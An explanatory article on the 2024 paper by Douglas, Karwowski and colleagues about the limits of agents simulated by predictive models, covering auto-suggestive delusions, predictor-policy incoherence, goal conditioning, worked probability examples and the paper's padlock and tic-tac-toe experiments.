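# Limitations of agents simulated by predictive models: auto-suggestive delusions and predictor-policy incoherence

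## How is an agent made out of a predictive model?

A predictive model is a computer program that has learned from recorded data to predict what comes next, such as the next word of a text or the next move of a game. Language models are the best-known kind. They first learn to predict text, and post-training (further training on examples, preferences or rewards) then turns them into assistants. It takes very little to make a predictor act. For example, a model trained on the games of chess grandmasters might give, for any position, the probability that a grandmaster would play each legal move. Someone can make this model play chess by picking a move at random according to those probabilities, playing it, waiting for the opponent's reply, and consulting the model again.

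Using chess as an example, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that an excellent predictor of strong players usually does not make a strong player. This is surprising, and they argue that poor prediction is not the cause.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In chess, a grandmaster has a policy, and so does someone who moves pieces at random. A large archive of games contains games played by many different policies. A simulated agent is created by carrying out the actions that a predictive model predicts an agent would take. It also has a policy, built from the model's predictions, but this policy is not guaranteed to do as well as the policies that produced the archive.

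During training, people choose the moves and the model only forecasts them. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), a paper on language models, calls the model at this stage a "passive observer" because its output never affects what it observes. During play, each forecast becomes a move and is added to the record, so the model computes its next forecast from a record that it partly wrote. Language models produce text the same way. A program draws one token (a word or a piece of a word) from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and runs the model again.

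### Asking for success

A predictive model trained on games between ordinary players will play like an ordinary player. Goal conditioning can make it play better. The user specifies that the agent will reach its goal, such as winning the game, and the model predicts which actions are likely given that outcome.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) popularized this approach, using the same kind of neural network that underlies language models. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with acting for reward, had mostly worked by estimating how much reward each choice leads to, or by adjusting a policy step by step to increase reward. Chen and colleagues instead treated the problem somewhat like text. They wrote each recorded run as a repeating sequence of the reward still to come (the "return-to-go"), the state of the environment and the action, and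 trained the model to predict the actions.

To use the model, the user writes the desired return at the front of the sequence, for instance a 1 where 1 stands for success. The model outputs an action, the environment provides the next state, and the user lowers the desired return by any reward received. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the shortest path to a given point on a graph, and the training data are random walks that weren't aimed at that point. When the user asks for the highest possible return, the model can still build a short route by combining parts of those walks.

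So a simulated agent can outperform the agents it learned from, which makes the method attractive. Douglas and colleagues study a simplified version, in which the first token of the sequence has a fixed value meaning "this run ends in reward". The idea is still widely used. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, finds it in the post-training of language models, where developers collect a model's own answers, keep the good ones and train the model to imitate them. Russo summarizes what all these methods have in common as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed".

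### What Bayes' rule gives back

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, shows what such a request returns:

P(action | success) = P(action) × P(success | action) / P(success)

Every term refers to one situation, such as a position on the board. The denominator is the same for all actions, so the probability of an action given success is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of success after it. Douglas and colleagues write π for the policy that produced the data and G(π) for the policy this calculation gives.

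Both factors describe the recorded agents. The prior chance is how often they chose the action. The chance of success is how often they succeeded after choosing it, which depended on what they knew at the time and what they did next. The simulated agent may know less and may act differently afterward, but the formula doesn't account for these differences.

Even in the simplest case, a simulated agent conditioned on success acts differently from a person trying to win. Russo imagines two levers. The first wins with probability 0.495 and the second with probability 0.505, and the recorded player pulls each half the time, winning half the time overall. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the player pulled the first lever, given a win, is 0.5 × 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.495, and the probability for the second is 0.505. The simulated agent pulls the levers with these probabilities, so it chooses the worse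 one 49.5 per cent of the time. Its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is one per cent of the improvement it would get by always pulling the second lever and winning with probability 0.505.

The calculation is correct. Goal conditioning predicts what successful agents do, which is to pull the second lever slightly more often. People tend to read this prediction as an answer to "What should I do?", but the correct answer to that question is to pull the second lever.

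Conditioning a predictive model on a good outcome can produce a bad agent when the outcome depends partly on luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gambling game with three actions. One pays 1 every time, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. The recorded player chose each action a third of the time. If we condition on a reward of exactly 1, two-thirds of the matching runs took the safe action, and the other third took a gamble that happened to succeed but loses 2.5 on average. The simulated agent chooses actions in these same proportions, but its gambles don't always succeed, so its average return is (1/3 × −2.5) + (2/3 × 1), or about −0.17. The safe action would have guaranteed 1. Paster and colleagues stress that more data would not help, since the proportions are already exactly right.

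This is consistent with Russo's theorem that exact conditioning on success never lowers the chance of success. The figures in the gambling game imply that conditioning raises the chance of getting exactly 1 from one half to five-sixths, but the condition doesn't account for how much the losing gambles lose. The theorem also assumes that the recorded agents chose their actions based on the same state that the model is given. That is reasonable for chess, where everything is on the board, but much less so for people who write or trade based on information that isn't in their records.

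Douglas and colleagues measure the difference between two policies with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. It is the average, over all outcomes, of the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second, with each outcome weighted by its probability under the first. Using natural logarithms, the divergence between the conditioned policy and the recorded one is 0.00005 for the two levers and about 0.46 for the gambling game.

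### Simulators and simulacra

Asking for success is one way to pick out an agent from the many a model could imitate. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, calls the predictive model the simulator. It calls a character, an agent or anything else that appears when the model generates text a simulacrum (plural: simulacra). The essay compares the simulator to the laws of physics. These laws govern a student sitting an exam, but if the student gets a question wrong, we attribute the mistake to the student, not to the laws. The same laws govern rocks, which have no goals. On this view, goals and competence belong to simulacra, and asking whether the model "is an agent" confuses the simulator with its simulacra.

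Janus argues that a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, however low, up to a limit set by the model's own power. Training makes the model's predictions more accurate, but it does not push the simulated agents towards their goals. This bears on the chess puzzle, because a better predictor of weak players is also better at predicting their blunders. The essay also leaves for later the question of what happens when the training text omits information that helped determine how the text continued. Half of the 2024 paper is about a version of this question.

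Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a language model keeps a distribution of characters consistent with the text so far, rather than settling on one character and playing it as an actor with a script would. They call this distribution a superposition and say that each new piece of text narrows it.

Their illustration is the game of 20 questions, with the model as the player who has to think of an object. A human player picks something at the start and sticks to it. The model need not have picked anything: it produces answers that fit the earlier answers, and each one shrinks the set of objects still possible. Suppose the guesser gives up and asks what the object was. The model names one. If the guesser then has the model generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object, which fits the earlier answers just as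 well. There was no secret object. (As Shanahan and colleagues note, a hidden note in which the model writes down its choice would easily fix this.)

In a game of chess, likewise, the model's forecast after a few moves is a blend of what the various players who might have made those moves would do next, each weighted by how likely that player now is. Douglas and colleagues adopt this picture and formalize it for models that learn from a mixture of policies. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, still use it to describe what models learn from predicting text, but add that post-training draws out and refines one character, the assistant.

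### The 2024 paper and its claim

Raymond Douglas, Jacek Karwowski, Chan Bae, Andis Draguns and Victoria Krakovna posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 8 February 2024. Krakovna works at Google DeepMind, and the other four were fellows of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security. The paper appeared as a poster in May 2024 at the *Workshop on Large Language Models for Agents* in Vienna, part of ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

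The paper describes two ways simulated agents go wrong. In an auto-suggestive delusion, the agent treats its own action as evidence about a hidden variable, a fact that the recorded agents acted on but the model cannot observe. Other researchers had already described this problem. The paper's own contribution is predictor-policy incoherence, in which the agent chooses its current move as if someone less capable were going to make the later ones, so it avoids plans that need several good moves in a row.

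The paper's central claim is that both failures come from the structure of the data, so neither a larger model nor more of the same data will remove them. Training moves a model towards the true probabilities in its data, and scale brings it closer. But those probabilities describe the agents recorded in the data, who had their own information and made their own later moves. The simulated agent has different information and makes different later moves, so even a model that learned the probabilities exactly would be wrong about it.

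The paper limits this claim to tasks where the recorded agents relied on information that the model cannot access, or where no prompt or condition singles out the competent agents. Both failures are much less of a risk for a chess model that can pick out grandmasters' games by their label and sees the whole board as they did. The claim also covers only more data of the same kind. Douglas and colleagues argue that both failures go away if the model trains further on sequences that its own simulated agent produced, including the environment's real responses, because those sequences record what happens when this agent acts, rather than a better-informed or clumsier one.

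## Why does the agent take its own actions as evidence about the world?

Douglas and colleagues illustrate auto-suggestive delusions with a stock trader who always knows whether a price is about to rise or fall, perhaps from a private source of data. The trader buys before a rise and sells before a fall, and profits either way. Rises and falls are equally likely. Recordings of the trader include the actions and their results, but not what the trader knew. Every recording therefore shows either buying followed by a profit or selling followed by a profit.

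A model trained on these recordings correctly learns that the trader buys half the time, sells half the time and always makes a profit. If the model's predictions then decide the trades, the simulated agent buys or sells at random, without knowing where the price is going, and profits half the time. Yet the model forecasts a certain profit after either action, because no recording contains a loss. Goal conditioning doesn't help. Since every recorded run succeeded, conditioning on success leaves the probability of each action at one half.

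The trader's decision to buy is good evidence that the price will rise, because the trader knew it would. The simulated agent's decision appears in the record as the same word, "buy", so the model makes the same forecast from it, even though the decision came from a random draw and is no evidence about the price.

The problem was known before large language models existed. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) describes a statistician who fits a model to data and then uses it to simulate more. She would never add the simulated data to her evidence, because they only reflect what the model already contains. A simulated agent's actions are also sampled from a model, but an ordinary predictor treats each one as new evidence.

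### Conditioning and intervening

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021), a DeepMind technical report, explains the error with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and either arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings of the expert that leave out this knowledge, and then has to choose a box itself.

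Suppose it picks box 1. There are two ways to work out the probability that the prize is there. Conditioning treats the choice as an observation like any other and applies Bayes' rule. The expert opens box 1 with probability 1 if the prize is in it and 0 if it isn't, so:

P(prize in 1 | open 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

Intervening treats the choice as something set from outside, which carries no information about its usual causes. The notation for this is do(open 1). The model's chance of picking box 1, call it q, is the same wherever the prize is, so it cancels:

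P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = (q × 1/2) / (q × 1/2 + q × 1/2) = 1/2

Conditioning on the choice of box makes the prize certain whichever box the model picks, while treating the choice as an intervention gives the correct probability of one half. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects", so the agent should still update as usual on what it finds in the box.

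The two calculations agree if the model can see where the prize is, because the choice then gives no new information about its location. They also agree if the choice comes first and someone then puts the prize in the chosen box, because opening box 1 then guarantees a prize. Recordings of this second game would look exactly like recordings of the original game, with a box chosen and a prize found in it every time. Working out the effect of an intervention therefore requires knowing what causes what, which predicting the recordings perfectly does not require.

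### How a first guess sticks

The delusion produces only a bad forecast when the agent makes a single choice, but it also changes what the agent does when choices are repeated. Ortega and colleagues show this with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent.

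With these numbers, the agent gets stuck because it can lose on an arm and still become more confident in it. Suppose it begins by pulling arm 3 at random and wins nothing. The expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 when it is the best arm as when some other arm is, so conditioning on the pull multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best by six. The loss is three times as likely if arm 3 is not the best, so it divides the odds by three. Overall, the odds double, and the probability that arm 3 is best rises from 1/5 to 1/3. If the agent treats the pull as an intervention, only the loss counts, and the probability falls to 1/13.

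Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each method, with arm 1 as the best arm. In one conditioning run, the agent pulled arm 3 nineteen times, won five times and never tried arm 1. In another it settled mostly on arm 2, and in the third it found arm 1. In all three intervening runs, the agent tried several arms and ended up mostly on arm 1.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a similar game for 2,000 steps, varying how often the expert erred and how often the feedback was wrong. Learners that trained on the consequences of their own actions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Learners that trained only on recordings matched the expert in some settings and failed badly in others, with a sharp boundary between the two. When they failed, they could repeat their first random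 choice indefinitely, which was right one time in five. Failure was less common when the expert erred more often. This fits the arithmetic above, because a careless expert's choices are weaker evidence and the feedback can outweigh them.

The same researchers found that extra information can make such a learner worse. They trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert could see. When the learner trained on recordings could also see its last five steps, its performance fell. Those steps contain clues about the target, but also the learner's own actions.

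How serious the delusion is depends on where the evidence about the hidden variable comes from. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan et al., 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car trained on drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down when there is ice. The car hasn't heard the forecast, so it could infer from its own fast driving that there is no ice. Clear signs of ice on the road would soon correct the mistake. Vuorio and colleagues expect the delusion to be large when the expert behaves very consistently and the environment responds noisily, because the actions then look like the better evidence. They expect it to be small when the environment's responses provide most of the information.

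### Asking the expert, and why recordings fall short

Ortega and colleagues' remedy needs an expert during training. For each practice run, a program draws a value for the hidden variable and shows it only to the expert. At each step, the agent predicts what the expert would do and samples its own action from that prediction. The environment responds to the agent's action. The expert then reveals what they would have done in the agent's place, and training raises the probability that the agent assigns to the expert's choice.

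On the slot machine, the agent might pull arm 3 and lose, and the expert then points to arm 1. Over many runs, the agent learns to ignore its own pulls, which don't help predict the expert's next answer, and to use the wins and losses, which do. This is what it means for the agent to treat its actions as interventions. Ortega and colleagues call this training method counterfactual teaching. It resembles an older method called DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations a learner gets into. DAgger was meant to help learners that drift into situations missing from the recordings. Predicting the expert better reduces that problem but not the delusion.

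The agent does not acquire the expert's knowledge this way. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the equivalent limit for language models, where a student that can't see the teacher's reference material can in general learn only the average of what the teacher would do across the material the teacher might have seen.

Ortega and colleagues argue that, in general, the same training can't work with recordings and no expert. Suppose a recording begins with the trader buying, and the agent in training chooses to sell. The recording doesn't show what selling would have led to that day. A recording that begins with a sale doesn't help either, because it comes from a day when the price was about to fall, so it shows a profit. An archive of every possible sequence would have the same defect, because the hidden variable influenced which action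 was taken on which day. Training on recordings therefore requires some assumption about the hidden variable from outside the data.

Vuorio and colleagues later proved that recordings alone can be enough if there are infinitely many of them, each is infinitely long, the hidden variable stays the same throughout each one, and the expert tries every action in every situation infinitely often. Each recording then shows the results of wrong actions as well as right ones. The trader's recordings don't meet these conditions, because each contains a single correct trade. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, also treat the expert's policy as generally impossible to recover without further assumptions. They assume that unseen disturbances add to the expert's actions and stop mattering after a known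 number of steps. Even then, they recover only the best imitation possible from the visible history, which can fall short of the expert.

Another option is to tell the learner what causes what. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) did this for simulated robots on long tasks such as crossing a maze. Imitation methods that ignored hidden causes almost never succeeded. The new methods used a causal diagram to decide which observations were safe to rely on, and on average reached 90 per cent of the expert's success rate. The misleading clue in the paper's main example is a wind-disturbed compass rather than the agent's own action, so the result is more about hidden causes in general than about this delusion.

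Recordings of an expert who has to learn by experiment can avoid this problem. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) recorded an expert who began each task without knowing how five variables affected one another. The expert changed each variable in turn, watched what happened, and used the results to push one variable as high as possible. An agent trained only to imitate these recordings could do the same on new systems, including ones with a causal link that never occurred in training, and it earned close to the maximum reward. The expert acted only on what the experiments revealed, and the agent could run the same experiments and see the same results. The stock trader never had to find anything out, so the trader's recordings don't show how to do it.

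### Learning from real outcomes

Douglas and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the model on its simulated agent's own play, which doesn't require the expert. In an appendix, they derive why this works, starting with a game that has one hidden observation o, one action a and one resulting state s.

Let P(o) be the probability of the hidden observation, π(a | o) the probability that the expert takes action a after seeing o, and τ(s | a, o) the probability that the environment then moves to state s. P(a) is how often the expert takes action a overall. A model trained on the expert's recordings learns this forecast:

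Q(s | a) = Σ τ(s | a, o) × P(o) × π(a | o) / P(a), summed over o

By Bayes' rule, the last three factors together are the probability of o given that the expert chose a. This is where the action serves as evidence. The simulated agent, however, chooses without seeing o, so in its own play the action and the hidden observation are independent. The factor π(a | o) / P(a) becomes 1 and drops out. A model retrained on this play learns:

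Q(s | a) = Σ τ(s | a, o) × P(o), summed over o

In the trader example, the model forecasts the probability of a profit after buying. In the expert's recordings, a coming rise contributes 1 × 1/2 × 1 / (1/2) = 1 to this probability and a coming fall contributes 0, so the forecast is 1. In the agent's own play, a rise contributes 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 and a fall contributes 0 × 1/2 = 0, so the forecast is 1/2, which is correct.

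The derivation extends to longer games by replacing P(o) with the probability of o given the history so far. Earlier outcomes still count as evidence about the hidden variable, but the agent's earlier actions don't, because the agent chose them without seeing that variable.

The argument holds only if the environment supplies the outcomes in the new data and the hidden variable is drawn afresh, independently of what the agent does. Nobody needs to know the variable's value. If the trader's agent practised only on days when the price rose, it would wrongly learn that buying is always profitable.

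The first requirement is easy to overlook with a model that can generate outcomes as well as actions. If the trading model generated whole sequences by itself, it would produce "buy, profit" and "sell, profit" equally often, and retraining on them would teach it nothing new. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text goes back into its training data, relearning from it only confirms the model's delusions.

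Vuorio and colleagues' agent explores the environment and learns to infer the hidden variable from the environment's responses. It then estimates the hidden variable in each recording of the expert, and learns what the expert does for each value. In three simulated control tasks, this method performed as well as training with an expert's labels in two and nearly as well in the third.

Retraining on real outcomes corrects the trading agent's forecast but gives it no information about where the price is going, so it will still profit half the time. Knowing the true odds helps only an agent that can act on them, for example by declining to trade or looking for more information.

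### The padlock experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested their remedy on a simulated padlock with 15 on/off switches. The switches start in random positions, the player flips one per turn, and the padlock opens when all 15 match a secret code. Ten digits of the code are the same in every game and the other five are random. The experts in the training data know the whole code and flip only the switches that are wrong, so they need at most 15 moves.

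A model can learn the ten fixed digits from these games, but not the other five. It does learn that once an expert has flipped one of the last five switches, that switch is right. So when the model's own agent flips those switches, the model predicts that the padlock will open.

The model was a small three-layer transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The researchers first trained it for 2,000 steps on expert games, each written as the starting position, the switches flipped and a marker for success. They then had it play, marked the games in which it didn't find the code as failures, and trained it for another 2,000 steps on the results. For comparison, they trained a model for 4,000 steps on random play alone.

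The paper measures the delusion with the KL divergence, but its padlock experiment doesn't quite follow its formal definition. The definition compares the policy of someone who sees the hidden state with that of the model, which doesn't. For the stock trader this gives ln 2, about 0.69, and retraining would not reduce it because the agent would still be guessing. The padlock experiment instead compares the model's forecast that the padlock would open with the true probability. This comparison is closer to what the derivation is about.

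| Training | Delusion measure | Padlocks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games only | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then its own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random games only | not reported | 0.05% |

The delusion measure fell about eightfold. For scale, a forecast of certain success has a divergence of 1.3863 when the true probability is one in four, and of 0.1773 when it is about 84 per cent. In a smaller version of the game, with three fixed and three random digits, if the last three switches start at 000 and the agent flips each of them once, it passes through 000, 100, 110 and 111. These are four of the eight possible settings, so the padlock has an even chance of having opened. The model trained only on experts overestimates this probability, putting it close to 100 per cent.

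The expert games clearly helped. The model trained on random play succeeded 0.05 per cent of the time, which matches the share of settings visited by flipping each of the 15 switches once (at most 16 of 32,768). Douglas and colleagues see this as a reason to combine the two kinds of training, because a model can learn the structure of a task from plentiful recordings and then lose its delusions by training on a modest amount of its own play.

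But the agent's success rate at opening padlocks rose by less than one percentage point after retraining. Flipping each of the five unknown switches once visits at most 6 of their 32 settings, or 18.75 per cent, and the agent's success rate was below that figure both before and after retraining. Douglas and colleagues expect a retrained model to choose better strategies, such as trying more combinations, and there was plenty of room to improve. A player who flips one switch at a time in the right order can go through all 32 settings in 31 flips, and would open every padlock if the game allowed that many moves. The retrained model had mostly learned to predict its failures, possibly because its new training data came entirely from the first model's games, which would have contained few examples of a longer search.

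## Why does the agent play as if someone worse will finish the game?

Douglas and colleagues introduce predictor-policy incoherence with a card game in which nothing is hidden from the model. The player lays down three cards in a row, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds score 1. If the first card is a heart, the player scores 1 half the time, whatever the other two cards are. Every other sequence scores 0. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

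Suppose a model learns from players who pick every card at random. One game in eight is a win with three diamonds. Half of all games open with a heart, and half of those are wins, so these wins make up another quarter of all games. In total, 3/8 of games are wins, and only a third of those open with a diamond. A simulated agent conditioned on success therefore opens with a diamond a third of the time.

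If the agent opens with a diamond, it is certain to win. Every winning game that began with a diamond continued with two more, so the conditioned model gives those two cards probability 1. But the agent chooses its first card as though a random player will finish the game, because the calculation behind that choice uses the random players' success rate after a diamond, which is 1/4.

This problem gets worse as plans get longer. In a ten-card version, where only ten diamonds score 1, random players who open with a diamond succeed once in 512 games. The agent would open with a diamond once in 257 games, although it would then play the other nine diamonds every time.

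Douglas and colleagues also describe the problem as confusion about who is playing. Suppose one player in a hundred is an expert who always plays diamonds, and the rest play at random. About 98 per cent of diamond openings still come from random players, so someone who opens with a diamond will probably soon go wrong. With this mix of players, the agent opens with a diamond 35 per cent of the time, hardly more than before.

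### Retraining one round at a time

As before, G(π) is the policy that results from conditioning π on success. Douglas and colleagues call G the goal-conditioning operator:

G(π)(a | s) = P(a | s, success), when π plays the game

Retraining the model on the agent's own games and conditioning on success again applies G a second time. In the card game, after the first round, the agent always wins when it opens with a diamond and wins half the time when it opens with a heart, so each further round doubles the odds that it opens with a diamond.

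The table also gives the paper's measure of incoherence, written κ. It is the KL divergence between G(π) and π in each situation, added up over all situations:

κ(π) = Σ KL( G(π)(· | s) ‖ π(· | s) ), summed over s

| Rounds of G | Chance of opening with a diamond | Expected payoff | Incoherence κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random players) | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1.443 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.057 |
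| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 8/9 | 17/18 | 0.016 |

The first round makes the opening worse, but the payoff still rises from 3/8 to 2/3 because the agent stops wasting its diamond openings. If it had kept opening with a diamond half the time and also finished perfectly, its payoff would have been 3/4, so the mistaken opening reduces the payoff by 1/12 in that round. The second round only restores the opening to where the random players had it.

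The measure hardly registers this mistake. Of the initial 1.443, the opening contributes 0.057, and the rest comes from the second and third cards, where conditioning replaces a coin toss with a certain diamond. One round removes 96 per cent of the incoherence and leaves the agent with a worse opening than the players it learned from. (These figures leave out the situation after a diamond and then a heart, where no game can be won and G has no value.)

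A result of Russo's suggests another way to read κ. He proves that the relative improvement from conditioning in each situation equals the distance that conditioning moves the policy, measured by the χ² divergence, which is related to the KL divergence. A large gap between G(π) and π therefore means that another round would improve the policy a lot, and a gap of zero means that it would not improve the policy. A policy with no gap can still play badly. For example, a player who always opens with a heart has no incoherence, because it opens the same way in its wins as in all its games, but it earns only 1/2 no matter how many rounds follow.

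### The convergence theorem

The 2024 paper's main theorem excludes such players. It assumes that the starting policy gives every action some probability in every situation, that the game has a fixed number of moves, and that success is all or nothing and comes at the end. Under these assumptions, if the user applies G repeatedly, the policies converge to an optimal one and, as a corollary, κ converges to zero.

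When there is only one move to make, the proof is short. By Bayes' rule, each round multiplies an action's probability by its success rate and rescales. After k rounds, the odds between two actions a and b are:

π_k(a) / π_k(b) = π_0(a) / π_0(b) × ( P(success | a) / P(success | b) )^k

If a succeeds more often than b, the ratio in brackets exceeds 1 and its powers grow without limit, so the probability of choosing b falls towards zero, at a speed that depends on the ratio. With Russo's two levers, which win with probabilities 0.505 and 0.495, each round multiplies the odds of pulling the better lever by about 1.02, and the agent takes 230 rounds to reach the point where it pulls that lever 99 per cent of the time.

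For longer games, the proof works backwards from the last move. G's effect on later moves doesn't depend on how often the agent makes the earlier ones, so the last move settles first. Once later play is close to its best, the success rate after each earlier move is close to what it would be under the best later play, and the same argument applies to that move. In the card game, the later cards settle in one round and the opening move settles after that. A planner that works out the last card first and reasons back from it would not need these rounds. Douglas and colleagues note that the search methods behind the strongest game-playing programs can be seen as a way to fix incoherence.

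*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) proves that, when actions have predictable effects, retraining for several rounds gives the same policies as conditioning once with the reward counted more heavily. The card game shows why this is plausible. Suppose a user conditions the random players on winning k times in a row with the same three cards. Three diamonds always pass this test, and a heart opening passes with probability 1/2 to the power k. For k from 1 to 5, the share of diamond openings among those who pass is 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, exactly as in the table. The user can get the same improvement by conditioning harder each time the agent acts or by retraining in advance. The equivalence fails when chance affects what happens between moves, because selecting whole games then also selects for luck that the agent can't reproduce.

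### Gaps in the proof

The published proof also has a problem with games that involve chance. The appendix describes the limiting policy using the fixed sequences of actions with the highest chance of success, and it allows a move at a given step if one of those sequences has that move at that step. Suppose the first move does nothing, a coin then lands in plain view, and the player must name the side that came up. Any fixed answer is right half the time, so both answers belong to a best sequence, and the appendix's formula gives a player who guesses. Applying G instead produces a player who looks at the coin and always wins. The formula misses this player because a fixed sequence of actions can't react to chance events.

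The appendix also states that two equally good actions keep their original odds. This is true of a single move but false of longer games. Suppose a first heart always pays 1 in the card game, so that both openings are equally good, and the random players choose them equally often. In the first round, the random players still win only 1/4 of the time after a diamond, but always after a heart, so the probability that the agent opens with a diamond falls from 1/2 to 1/5. It stays at 1/5 because both openings always win from then on. The random players' mistakes therefore permanently change how often the agent chooses each opening, but they don't lower its score.

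Two other mistakes are easier to fix. First, the theorem in the main text uses the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the current one, but the appendix reverses the order. In the card game, the main text's version falls from ln 3 after one round towards zero. The appendix's version is infinite whenever the current policy sometimes plays a card that the optimal policy never plays, which is the case after every round of the game. Second, G requires dividing by the probability of success, which is zero in positions such as a diamond followed by a heart. Russo avoids this by assuming that success is possible from every position.

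### Why other proofs agree and one result seems not to

The conclusion holds despite these gaps, because other researchers have proved it in other ways, one of them before the 2024 paper. Reward-weighted regression is an older method of reinforcement learning that lets an agent play, then trains it to imitate its own actions, giving more weight to those that earned more reward. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, showed that each round multiplies the probability of an action by the average reward that follows it and divides by the average reward over all actions. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this is G. They proved that no round lowers the expected reward from any situation and that the policies converge to the best possible value, whether or not the environment involves chance. Their main proof requires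 rewards above zero, which excludes games where a loss is worth 0, but an appendix deals with the case where zero is allowed. Douglas and colleagues don't cite this work.

Russo's 2026 paper listed the convergence of repeated success conditioning as an open question, and *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) answered it. The proof covers environments with chance. It removes hopeless situations and treats any move into them as the end of the game. It also drops the assumption that the starting policy sometimes tries every action. Without that assumption, the agent converges to the best policy that uses only actions the original agents sometimes took. If none of the recorded players ever opened with a diamond, the agent won't learn to do so, however many times it is retrained this way.

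Brun and Sun also bound how long convergence takes. For a single choice, the number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy. For longer problems in which later rewards count for less, their bound grows as a power of the accuracy, and that power can be arbitrarily large. They call this slow compared with standard planning methods, but see an advantage in a policy that changes gradually, because it is less likely to lead to situations its data don't cover. All these results assume unlimited data and a model that fits them perfectly.

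*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) appears to contradict the 2021 proof, which has nearly the same lead authors. Upside-down reinforcement learning trains an agent to follow commands such as "reach this goal in this many steps". It relabels every run with the goal the agent reached, so a failed attempt at one goal becomes a successful example of another. The paper shows that this method can fail to reach the best policy however long it runs.

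In the paper's example, the agent is told at random which of two destinations to reach, such as left or right, and makes one move. In one of the settings tested, a move reaches its intended destination 60 per cent of the time and the other one 40 per cent. The best agent always moves towards the goal, so it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Among its runs that ended on the left, it had moved left in 60 per cent and right in 40 per cent, because it was sent each way equally often. An agent trained on all the runs therefore moves left only 60 per cent of the time when told to go left, and its success rate drops to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent. Further rounds of training give the same figures.

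G would keep only the runs in which the agent was told to go left and got there. Each round then multiplies the odds of moving left by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the chance of the correct move rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.69, 0.77 and so on towards 1. Relabelling undoes this progress because it adds runs in which the agent was trying to do something else.

*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) shows that if upside-down reinforcement learning keeps only runs that fulfilled their own command, it becomes reward-weighted regression, and the convergence proof applies. The agent then learns more slowly because it has far fewer runs to learn from. The paper also shows that an agent that keeps all the runs converges to the best policy when actions have fully predictable effects and, under some further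 conditions, comes close when the effects are nearly predictable. The theorem of the 2024 paper concerns a safe case, since its agent has one goal and always asks for it.

### Tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested their prediction on tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moves at random. They first trained a transformer with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games. They then conditioned it on victory, recorded 10,000 of its games and trained it further on those, and repeated this process once. They ran the experiment four times and averaged the results, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half.

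| Rounds of retraining | Unconditioned score, moving first | Conditioned score, moving first | Conditioned score, moving second | KL measure, moving first | KL measure, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5725 | 0.7125 | 0.615 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.8225 | 0.6775 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| 2 | 0.7675 | 0.8325 | 0.6825 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The conditioned agent's play improved, mostly in the first round. In the second round, its score when moving first rose by 0.01, which is not much more than chance could produce with 8,000 games per score.

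The theory predicts that after a round of retraining on the conditioned agent's games, the unconditioned model should play as the conditioned agent did before the retraining. The scores matched closely after one round, at 0.725 for the unconditioned model and 0.7125 for the earlier conditioned agent. They matched less well a round later, at 0.7675 and 0.8225. The model always moved first in the new training games, and its unconditioned score when moving second stayed at about 0.32 to 0.33. This suggests that the gain came from those games rather than from extra training alone.

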